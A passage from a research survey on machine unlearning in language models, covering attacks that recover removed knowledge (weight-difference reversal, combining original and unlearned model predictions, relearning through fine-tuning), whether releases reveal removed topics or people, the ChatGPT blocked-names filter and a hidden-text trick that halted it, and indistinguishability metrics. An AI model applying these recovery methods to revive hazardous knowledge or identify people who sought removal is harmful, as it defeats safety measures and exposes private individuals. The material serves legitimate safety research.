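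There seems to be no published test of this kind of weight extrapolation on an unlearned language model. The closest experiment is in *Learning from Oblivion* (2025), which makes a network forget gradually by fine-tuning it on smaller and smaller parts of its training data, then uses the series of weights to predict a model that would know more than the first one. To check the method, the paper used the later weights of a small image classifier, which has about 25,000 weights, to predict its known starting weights. The predicted weights were closer to the true starting weights than to those after the first step of forgetting. This suggests that forgetting can change weights regularly enough to extrapolate, at least in a tiny network, but an observer of an unlearned language model would usually have only two sets of weights to work from.

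Choosing the step size would also be difficult. *SAGE* (2026) notes that unlearning with a single task vector is sensitive to how the vector is scaled and to the fine-tuning settings, and the reverse operation probably is too. The effect may also spread beyond the target. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), subtracting the task vector for one set of Harry Potter text from the small model Phi-1.5 also cut its score on a second, related set by 34.71%. An observer who reversed the difference might therefore strengthen related material that nobody had asked to remove, and could not easily distinguish it from the target.

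### Applying the difference to another model

If the developer improves the unlearned model and releases a new version, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, an observer could try to combine its abilities with the removed knowledge by computing $\theta_{\text{new}}-(\theta_u-\theta_0)$.

The closest evidence comes from work on keeping knowledge removed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) unlearns one copy of a base model, fine-tunes another for a different purpose and adds the unlearning difference to the fine-tuned copy. The aim is to keep the unlearning in force after customers fine-tune a model, without having to repeat it. The paper finds that this is effective and takes little compute, and that it works better with the paper's own unlearning method than with the alternatives tested. Unlearning differences can therefore carry over between models with the same base, but whether subtracting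 one restores knowledge in a fine-tuned model remains untested.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* does test the restoring direction, but with activations instead of weights. The researchers took a model trained on TOFU's invented authors and made one copy forget one group of authors and a second copy forget another. They measured how unlearning had shifted the second copy's activations and subtracted that shift from the first copy's activations while it answered questions. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The shift came only from questions about other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. Random directions of matched size recovered much less.

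These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forgotten questions. The method is also of little use as an attack, since computing the shift requires the original model. The result is more interesting as evidence that forgetting one author shifts a model in much the same way as forgetting another. If so, an observer could perhaps measure the shift on one pair of models and apply it to a later unlearned model whose original is private.

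All of this assumes the models started from the same weights. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, propose a way around this for models that match images with text. They record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a fixed set of images and a fixed set of text prompts, then edit a different model to show the same changes. Using another model's record gave 74–80% of the improvement that the edited model's own record gave. The method also worked for models that match audio with text, but a chatbot has no built-in similarity score to record.

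### Combining the two models' predictions

An observer can also extrapolate beyond the original model without editing any weights, by combining the next-token probabilities of the original and unlearned models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this with models before and after exact unlearning in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later published at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. An exactly unlearned model holds no suppressed copy of the removed content, so the information leaked through the difference between the two models.

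They treat the original model's prediction as a compromise between the retrained model's prediction and that of an ideal predictor $q$ of the removed text:

$$p_{\text{before}}\propto p_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;q^{\,\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the removed text. Solving for $q$, with $w=1/\lambda$, gives

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{after}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}})+\text{constant},\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\propto\frac{p_{\text{before}}^{\,w}}{p_{\text{after}}^{\,w-1}}.$$

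The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula returns the original model, and larger values go past it. Suppose that the models have three candidates for Montenegro's genre and the observer sets $w=2$:

| Genre | Before | After | Before² ÷ after | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical fiction | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Romance | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.1875 | 0.12 |
| Mystery | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

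Dividing each number by their sum, 1.5625, gives the probabilities in the last column, which add up to 1. Romance stays one and a half times as likely as mystery throughout, because unlearning changed only how likely historical fiction was relative to both.

In this example the original model already ranked the right answer first, so combining the two models only makes the observer more confident. The combination is more useful when the original narrowly ranks a wrong answer first. For example, if unlearning lowered the probability of historical fiction from 0.40 to 0.10, and raised romance from 0.45 to 0.60 and the third option from 0.15 to 0.30, both models would answer "romance", but the combination would give historical fiction about 80%.

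The division can give very rare tokens high scores. A nonsense token with probability $10^{-6}$ before unlearning and $10^{-13}$ after would score 10 in the table's fourth column, higher than any genre. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the original model is at least $10^{-5}$ times that of its most likely token.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) points out that image generators have used this formula for guidance since 2022, and applies it to recover text that fine-tuning has implanted in a model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to go past a base model, to try to make failures that fine-tuning suppressed common enough to measure.

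For their tests, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on a whole dataset, then started again from the pretrained weights and left out 10% of the data. The attacker sees both models' token probabilities and knows how each removed item begins. For TOFU this is the question, and for the news articles and biology sentences it is the first half of the text. The guidance scale was 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the share of removed items for which the output contained the whole missing part, with its words in the right order:

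| Dataset and model | Retrained model alone | Original alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE), Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles (MUSE), Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU), Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU), Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

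The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because an attacker with both models could always use the original alone. Releasing the retrained model made the removed text easier to extract in every case, although most items still could not be extracted. In another test with 1,000 invented patient records, 100 of them removed, the share extracted rose from 14% to 21%. The advantage shrank when the original had trained on the text for longer, because it could then reproduce more of the text on its own.

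The attack requires a known prefix, which is a serious restriction. It completes a text about Montenegro for someone who already has the question, but it doesn't reveal which author to ask about. The reconstruction from embedding tables in *TRACE* needs no such starting point. An attacker may also struggle to choose $w$. Wu and colleagues compared values by checking the output against the true text, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But they used the same two values for all three datasets, so precise tuning may not be necessary.

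In tests by Wu and colleagues, approximate unlearning leaked less than exact unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the combined attack recovered 7.3% of the items after gradient ascent, 8.0% after NPO and 9.0% after gradient difference, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning and 7.0% for the original model alone. They attribute this to general damage from approximate unlearning, which adds differences between the models that are unrelated to the forget set. That is plausible, but they used a guidance scale of 1.2 for the approximate methods and 2.0 for exact unlearning, so the weaker guidance may explain some of the gap.

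Protecting the exactly unlearned model proved difficult. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, ten times as much as had been removed, lowered the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise during training lowered it nearly to the level reached with the original model alone, but badly damaged performance on retained text.

### How much comes back with only the unlearned model

Someone who has only the unlearned model has no difference to reverse, but they can still train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns. It often does, even when the new training is unrelated to the removed material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, measured how well a model could recite BBC news articles. Its score was 58.40 before unlearning and 2.53 after NPO. Fine-tuning on an unrelated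 reasoning task brought it back to 57.27. When unlearning included an added penalty that makes the model less sensitive to later fine-tuning, the score stayed at 0.

The amount that returns varies enormously, and the name of the unlearning method is a poor guide to it. In August 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors with eight methods. They fine-tuned a selection of these on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on *other* forgotten authors. A fact counted as revived if the model's answer recovered at least half of the original model's score. The researchers also sorted some of the models by how deeply unlearning had removed the knowledge, using a separate test that transplants activations between models:

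| Unlearned models | Forgotten facts revived |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference, deep removal | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow removal | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep removal | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow removal | 69.5% |
| DPO with refusals | 2.0% |

The same loss can therefore produce a model from which most of the forgotten facts can be recovered, or almost none. Settings such as training length presumably explain the difference.

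A model can also seem resistant to recovery because its general abilities have collapsed. On the WMDP benchmark, Ataee and Triantafillou found that further training restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after Adaptive-RMU, but little in collapsed models. Collapse doesn't explain Song and colleagues' result for gradient difference, since models with deep removal scored higher on general usefulness (0.56) than those with shallow removal (0.44). Song and colleagues give no such figure for RMU.

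Wang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark show that an unlearning method that suppresses more knowledge at first doesn't necessarily suppress it for longer. The original model answered 64% of the questions correctly, the RMU version 32% and the NPO version 48%. During later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, accuracy averaged 58% for RMU and 53% for NPO.

Song and colleagues also tried to forecast recovery before any further training, using a measure called J-Access. It asks questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them. When the model doesn't say the name, J-Access translates activations from the middle and later layers into words and checks whether part of the name is among the top ten. A score of 0 matches a model that never learned about the authors, and 1 matches the original model. The median score was 0.69 across all 398 models, 0.00 for NPO, and 1.00 for one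 kind of refusal training.

Models with higher scores recovered in fewer training steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (0.35). However, the score was no better than chance at predicting *which* facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found a shift common to unlearned authors, which fits this explanation. An outsider couldn't easily use the score to predict recovery, because calculating it requires the forgotten names, the original model and a retrained one.

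### Does relearning retrace the unlearning step?

If unlearning pushes a model's weights in some direction, later training that revives the knowledge may be pushing them back. The observer would then be partly reversing the weight difference without having seen it.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (February 2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues tested this in two-layer networks small enough to read directly. The networks learn Boolean formulas such as "($x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$) or ($x_5$ and $x_6$ and $x_7$ and $x_8$)". Each bracketed clause stands for one piece of knowledge, and its variables have visible weights in the first layer. The researchers used three methods to remove a clause and then trained the network again, sometimes using only examples of the *other* clauses.

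After removal with a task vector, training on the other clauses brought the missing one back in 83% of runs, typically within 14 passes over the data. After gradient ascent it came back in 46%, typically within 37. The third method trained a fresh network to imitate the old one on everything except the target. That network never recovered the clause from the others within the 60 passes allowed, which makes sense, since it had started from random weights and had no earlier state to return to. (When clauses shared variables, it recovered in 6% of runs.)

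To see where the weights went, they split the later movement $d_f$ into a part parallel to the unlearning step $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it. They report the parallel fraction

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

This was 0.91–1.00 after task-vector removal and 0.71–1.00 after gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues conclude that relearning reverses the unlearning step and doesn't just drift at random.

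The fraction is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a ratio of lengths and has no sign, so weights that moved further from the original along the same line would also score 1. The recovery of the clause makes a return toward the original weights more likely but doesn't measure it. Each vector also covers only the four to eight weights that link one neuron to one clause, and in so few dimensions two random directions have an average parallel fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training that raises or lowers all of a clause's weights together would by itself make both vectors point almost the same way. The clauses that nobody removed also had high fractions, which suggests that this explains some of the effect.

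Wang and colleagues measured the signed cosine between the weight change from unlearning and the change from later fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter language model. After NPO, it was −0.41. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the weights did move back towards the original. For each unit of distance they travelled, they moved about 0.41 straight back along the unlearning direction and 0.91 at right angles to it. With the added penalty against later fine-tuning, the cosine was 0.09, and much less of the knowledge returned.

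The activations can return more completely than this. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's accuracy from 78.9% to 0, and relearning restored it to 78.2%. Unlearning moved the model's activations a distance of 31.66 from the original model's, on the paper's measure, and relearning reduced that distance to 1.04.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for such quick returns. It splits the activations into directions and proves, for a simplified linear version of training on data similar to the forget set, that relearning undoes a share

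$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

of the unlearning shift along direction $k$ after $T$ steps, where $\sigma_k$ is how much the activations vary along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps. Relearning would then restore the main directions almost at once and leave the minor ones where unlearning had put them.

According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a larger distance between the original and unlearned weights doesn't necessarily make the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. A large change may mostly damage weights that retained knowledge depends on, while a small change can resist recovery well if it alters the weights the forgotten knowledge needs.

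## Does publishing an unlearned model advertise what its developer considers dangerous or private?

Developers usually remove a topic from a model because they think it is dangerous, private or a legal risk. Anyone who works out what the topic was also learns of that judgment, even if the removed knowledge never comes back. For dangerous knowledge, this matters only under a combination of conditions that is probably uncommon. Fewer conditions are needed for a private person to be harmed, because the name alone may be what had to stay secret.

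In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. His taxonomy includes data hazards, where specific data such as a weapon blueprint is dangerous, and attention hazards, where drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even if people already know the idea. Recovering dangerous facts from an unlearned model would be a data hazard, while learning only which topic the developer removed is closer to an attention hazard.

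The argument that an unlearned model advertises its target has four premises:

1. An observer can get both the unlearned model and the original, or a good substitute for the original.
2. Comparing the two models names the removed topic.
3. The topic was not already public.
4. Knowing the topic saves an attacker real effort.

The conclusion needs all four.

### Finding a model to compare with

In some cases anyone can download both the original and the unlearned model, as with the Harry Potter model and the unlearned Zephyr-7B from Li and colleagues. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A developer who replaces a public model with an unlearned one therefore can't stop people from comparing it with old copies. The comparison may not require the exact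 original either, since Minder and colleagues could still identify fine-tuning topics when they compared a model with a much earlier version.

An observer who has the original model can question it directly, so comparing it with the unlearned version adds at most a hint about what to ask. If the developer never releases the original, unlearning protects much more, because observers have to rely on odd refusals and gaps in the unlearned model alone. Publishing an unlearned copy of a model that is already public is the worst tradeoff, since it gives observers the clearest hint and keeps the least from them.

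Comparing a model with a close relative doesn't always reveal what was removed. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and reported that it had left material about cyberattacks out of the training. (This wasn't unlearning in the strict sense, which means removing knowledge from a finished model.) An observer could compare the model with the earlier Kimi K3, which is also open-weight. But according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of domains, so many differences between the two could be unrelated to the missing material.

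Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro would mislead the observer, because it would show a model that had become far better at hacking. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. The effect of the cuts shows when K3.1 Pro is compared with a version that Moonshot trained without them, which solved 90.5%. Moonshot published that version's score but apparently not its weights.

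Even with the right pair of models, some removed topics are easier to identify than others. Researchers have recovered invented people and much of the wording of small forget sets. For hazardous biology and computer security, they have mostly found a few related words and damaged knowledge of school subjects.

### What developers announce themselves

An unlearned model often reveals little new about the broad category of removed content, because the developer has already announced it. Li and colleagues disclosed the most. They published the WMDP questions, and the first version of WMDP listed 22 categories of knowledge across biology, chemistry and computer security, with the number of questions in each. They also gave examples of the keywords they had used for unlearning and described where the forget-set text came from. An observer who compared their models and concluded that the target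 was biology and computer security would have learned less than the paper's abstract states.

The researchers were more careful with the details. They excluded questions that domain experts flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two further experts checked every question, and outside lawyers helped the researchers assess the benchmark against US export-control rules. The researchers kept 122 biology questions private and wrote that some areas of dual-use biology (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) can't appear in a public benchmark at all. The published questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, lies near it or is a component of it, because the researchers thought collecting the dangerous material itself would help attackers.

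OpenAI gave a much shorter description in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It wrote that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The description includes no finer list of topics and no figure for how much text the filters removed.

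Moonshot disclosed both the category of data it removed and the size of the effect. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot made the cuts after noticing that hacking ability rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points the version without cuts had gained over K3.

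| Model or benchmark | What the developer announced | What the developer kept back |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 22 categories and thousands of questions | 122 biology questions and some areas of biology altogether |
| gpt-oss | A filter for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | The filtered text and any finer list of topics |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cuts to cyberattack material at two stages of training, with test scores for both versions | The material itself and the version without cuts |

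The general category of the removed content, then, was usually already public. A defender of the advertisement argument can reply that developers withhold the details for a reason, and that a comparison might expose them.

### Could a comparison reveal more than the announcement?

Suppose a developer announces that a model no longer knows certain fantasy novels. The original model could discuss 1,000 novels, 60 of them fantasy, so the announcement leaves 60 candidates. If an observer then compared the two models and picked out three titles, they would have learned something the developer chose not to publish, even though the announcement was accurate.

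Deepak and colleagues warn that working out what a model has unlearned may reveal "the internal policies of model creators", as well as sensitive training data. A private list of topics to remove would be such a policy. In their experiments, they identified individual forgotten questions, and the word list in *TRACE* can be just as specific when the forget set is small. So there is some reason to think a comparison could reveal more than the category of the removed content.

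The published results for hazardous subjects are much less specific. MNEME, the crosscoder system that Kassem and colleagues ran on RMU models, predicted damage to subjects like those in a university exam, which are broader than many of WMDP's categories. Damage from unlearning also tends to spread to nearby topics, which makes the target even harder to identify.

WMDP is an unusually good test case because experts withheld 122 of its questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues tested models on these questions before and after unlearning with CUT, and both times accuracy was similar to accuracy on the published biology questions. Unlearning from related text had therefore removed the withheld knowledge too, without singling it out. An observer who asked both sets of questions would see accuracy drop by about the same amount on each, and could not tell from the drops which questions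 the experts had withheld.

That protection comes from training the model to forget related material instead of the sensitive documents themselves. If a developer used the sensitive documents, the finer list would be the forget set, and a comparison might recover part of it. The risk would be greatest with a few documents on a narrow subject and smaller with thousands of papers from across a field.

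Nobody seems to have shown that an outsider can recover a secret sublist after a developer has announced only the category. Researchers could test this by taking 40 of TOFU's invented authors who write in the same genre, making a model unlearn five of them, and telling a separate team only the genre. A team that guessed five names at random would get 0.625 right on average, so three correct names would be notable. Repeating the test with different forget sets would show how much a developer gains by using stand-ins.

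### What the topic is worth to an attacker

A finer list could be valuable because it contains expert judgment. Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's questions, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. Someone who wanted to do harm but lacked their training might not know which of many possible subjects were seriously dangerous, so even a short list without instructions would save them some searching. This is the best argument for the last premise, and it applies mainly to subjects whose danger isn't obvious to outsiders.

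The concern seems weak when the removed content is a broad category such as biology. Anyone interested in misusing biology already knows that it can be dangerous, and they don't gain skill, equipment or a capable model by learning the name of the field. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, illustrate the difference between knowing the topic and having the ability. OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model for misuse in biology and chemistry and in computer security. Although the company knew what it had filtered out and used its own training systems, the model didn't reach the level that OpenAI classifies as High capability in either area.

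The gpt-oss result doesn't carry over directly to unlearned models, because OpenAI had filtered the training data beforehand and gpt-oss may never have learned much of the material. Approximate unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, where later training can revive it. Knowing which topic was removed might then be more useful to someone trying to recover that knowledge.

An attacker doesn't always need to know the removed topic to revive it, because Wang and colleagues found that training on an unrelated task can also revive removed knowledge. An attacker who did this by accident would still have to know what to ask, so knowing the topic would help then. If the developer had announced the category, such as computer security, the attacker would already know it.

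The argument that publishing an unlearned model advertises what its developer considers dangerous or private is weak for the removals that developers have described publicly. Three choices by the developer would make it stronger: releasing an unlearned version of a model that is already public, training it to forget a small set of sensitive documents, and choosing a subject that few people recognize as dangerous.

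### When the name is the secret

When the removed content is personal data, an unlearned model can cause harm just by revealing whose data it was, even if the observer does nothing further with the name. A developer who removes information about people on request has good reason not to publish their names, so those names normally aren't public. An observer may not need the original model to find them, since Au and colleagues identified forgotten people from text replies alone.

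Removing content also creates a second secret, the fact that someone wanted it removed. Suppose a developer removed information about an old court case from a model at the request of a novelist named Carmen Montenegro. Someone with only the original model might get details of the case by asking, but wouldn't know that anybody had wanted it removed. Someone with both models could learn about the case and infer that somebody cared enough to object. Even someone with only the unlearned model might notice that it answered questions about Montenegro's books freely but declined every question about court cases.

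The large number of names to search protects private people only from someone who wants to find every removed person. A journalist, an estranged relative or an employer checking an applicant has only one name to test. They can ask the model a few dozen questions about that person and compare the answers with those it gives to the same questions about similar people.

An observer can learn something from a refusal only if the model answers questions about similar people. People with a modest public profile may therefore be the most exposed, because others expect the model to have some information about them.

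### The names ChatGPT would not say

One documented example from 2024 involved an output filter rather than unlearning. On November 26, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT couldn't handle the name "David Mayer". The news site 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message. The same happened with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

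Other users soon found three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI had placed a fixed filter between the model and the user, which stopped the reply and ended the session. The filter didn't apply when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. This gave users something like an original model to compare with, and the comparison showed that the block was outside the model.

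Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements about a bribery case. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a commenter on the site noticed the block on Hood's name about a month later, a year and a half before the other blocks came to light. Very few people paid attention until the more mysterious "David Mayer" prompted a search, and users then quickly assembled the list of blocked names.

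People who saw the list tried to guess why each name was on it, but the block gave them little information. Some speculated, without evidence, that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the Rothschild family, was involved. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Zittrain had not asked for the block, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* Turley, who had complained publicly about false accusations in ChatGPT's answers, told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Ars Technica tried the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT handled it normally.

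An observer who assumed that each person had demanded removal would therefore probably have been wrong about at least half of the six names. Observers of an unlearned model could make the same mistake, because a trace may show that a developer removed information about somebody without showing who asked for it or why. They may also suspect other people with the same name. One of the David Mayers whom reporters identified was a theater professor who had already suffered for years because a man on a terrorism watch list had used that name as an alias.

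People who knew a blocked name could also use it to interfere with ChatGPT. Ars Technica reported that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Someone might disrupt an unlearned model in a similar way by slipping the removed topic into a document, especially if the model produces gibberish on that topic. This seems to be untested.

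OpenAI's filter on the name "David Mayer" was easier to spot than most unlearning would be, because it always produced an error. A model that had learned substitute answers might confidently give the wrong profession for Montenegro, and users would be unlikely to notice and report it. The filter was also easier to undo, and OpenAI was able to lift the block on "David Mayer" within about a week. A developer that had unlearned the wrong person in an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but old copies would still contain the trace of the unlearning.

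### Announcing a removal or keeping quiet

A developer deciding whether to announce a removal has to consider how likely people are to discover it anyway. Let $q_0$ be the probability that somebody who would misuse the topic finds it if the developer keeps quiet, and $q_1$ the probability if the developer makes an announcement. If the resulting harm is $H$, the expected cost of the announcement is

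$$(q_1-q_0)H.$$

For a category such as hazardous biology, $q_0$ is already close to 1, so announcing it costs almost nothing. For a private person, $q_0$ might be 0.05. Publishing the name would raise the probability to 1, and 95% of the possible harm would come from the announcement itself. (The 5% is invented, but the contrast between the cases doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

In this calculation, better detection methods raise $q_0$, so keeping quiet protects less. The early history of the ChatGPT filter fits this pattern, since silence worked reasonably well until many people started looking.

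Even a general statement that a developer removes personal data carries some risk, because it encourages observers to look for traces of unlearning and makes a positive result from a detector more believable.

Announcing that a model has undergone unlearning helps users know when its answers are unreliable. After RMU, Zephyr-7B gave very poor answers to many harmless biology questions, and a student who didn't know about the unlearning could mistake a side effect for a fact about biology. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A security team choosing a model for that work would want to know if the developer had deliberately reduced the relevant skills.

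Li and colleagues propose giving specialists the unrestricted version once the provider has verified their identity and intended use. This also requires an announcement, because few specialists would apply if they didn't know that the public version had gone through unlearning.

Regulators may want evidence too. Baptista reports that China proposed banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware, and limiting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, about a week before the Kimi announcement. Rules like these would give developers a reason to document what they had removed, though not necessarily to publish all of it.

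Moonshot's pair of scores is a useful compromise because it shows how much the cuts changed without listing the removed material. Readers can also see that the company had not removed the ability altogether, since the released model still solved 81% of the tasks. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without the version it kept, but the comparison is more informative than a statement that the company filtered its data.

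Developers need a different compromise for personal data. The New York Times quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT might not provide "certain information about people to protect their privacy", but the company wouldn't comment on individual cases. Describing the policy publicly and keeping the names private is sensible, but the developer should tell the people affected what it has done. A private explanation would have answered Turley's complaint about the lack of transparency without making anything public.

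A developer might also want to publish how many people it has removed, to show that it honors removal requests. If the number is small, publishing it could help an attacker, because the search by Au and colleagues was better at ranking the removed people than at counting them. A rounded total covering many requests would be safer.

An outside reviewer could see details that the public can't. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss for misuse (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and told METR why it rejected the others. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones. A reviewer could similarly check a confidential removal list and report publicly whether it matched the developer's description.

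## Making an unlearned model look as if it had never learned

To hide a removal, a developer needs a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained without the removed data. This looks achievable when people can only read the model's answers, but much harder when they have its weights. Even full retraining can't hide the removal from someone who still has the original model. If the developer succeeded, the people who asked for the removal would also lose evidence that it had happened.

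### What "no trace" means depends on the observer

Suppose someone receives a model that is equally likely to be an unlearned model $M_u$ or a retrained one $M_r$. They run a test $T$ that returns 1 for "unlearned" and 0 for "retrained". The test's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(T)=\big|P[T(M_u)=1]-P[T(M_r)=1]\big|.$$

The best guess based on the test is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{Adv})/2$. With an advantage of 0, the guess is no better than a coin flip, and with an advantage of 0.9, it is right 95% of the time. Unlearning leaves no trace for a given observer if every test they can run has an advantage close to zero. The probabilities account for randomness in training, since retraining with different random seeds produces different models.

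Chen and colleagues' classifiers measure something else. They separate unlearned models from originals, and a perfectly retrained model would differ from the original too.

An observer with more access to a model can run more tests, so one person can detect unlearning that another would miss. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the outputs nearly matched and someone who saw only those could hardly have told the models apart. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster.

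A stricter definition requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M_u\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M_r\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with $M_u$ and $M_r$ swapped, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. This covers every test on the weights at once. It comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Maini and colleagues note that such a condition is hard to verify after the fact. A 2023 competition on unlearning compared distributions of models by training and unlearning more than 500 copies, which nobody can afford to do with large language models.

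### Forget quality compares answers, one pair of models at a time

TOFU's forget quality gets by with one unlearned and one retrained model by treating the questions as the sample. In symbols, the truth ratio it uses for a forgotten question $q$ is

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a reworded true answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction"), the $\hat a_i$ are five false ones in the same form, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. If $F_u$ and $F_r$ are the cumulative distributions of this ratio in the two models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

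$$D=\sup_t\,|F_u(t)-F_r(t)|.$$

Forget quality is the resulting p-value. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a useful approximation for $n$ forgotten questions:

$$p\approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}.$$

A model with the same gap can therefore pass or fail depending on the size of the forget set. With $D=0.2$, the p-value is about 0.40 for two authors (40 questions) and about 0.0000002 for twenty authors (400 questions). With only Montenegro's 20 questions, the model would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the curves were roughly 43 percentage points apart. A pass on a small forget set is weak evidence that nobody could detect the unlearning.

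Maini and colleagues compared whole distributions because a t-test would mostly compare averages. They avoided raw probabilities because even two retrained models can differ in those. But the resulting test ignores almost everything else about a model. When they compared Llama-2-7B with the much smaller Phi-1.5, both trained and tested on the same authors, the p-value was 0.90, even though anyone who chatted with the two models could tell them apart.

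*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality changes significantly depending on whether the evaluation uses the original answers or paraphrases. An unlearned model could therefore match a retrained model on one wording but not on the other.

### Forgetting too strongly is also a leak

If a model assigns lower probability to a removed article than to articles it was never trained on, someone probably trained it to do so. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a membership inference attack, a method for inferring whether a text was in the training data. The attack uses the least probable tokens in each text, because a model usually assigns very low probability to few tokens in text it was trained on.

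They summarize the attack with a number called AUC. Here it is the chance that a random article from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random article it never saw. The original model's AUC is close to 0, because it has trained on the forget set and finds it very familiar. A retrained model's should be near 0.5. Privacy leakage is the relative difference from the retrained model:

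$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(M_u)-\text{AUC}(M_r)}{\text{AUC}(M_r)}.$$

Negative values mean the model has forgotten too little, and positive values mean too much. An observer can exploit either error, because a test that is nearly always wrong becomes nearly always right when its answers are reversed.

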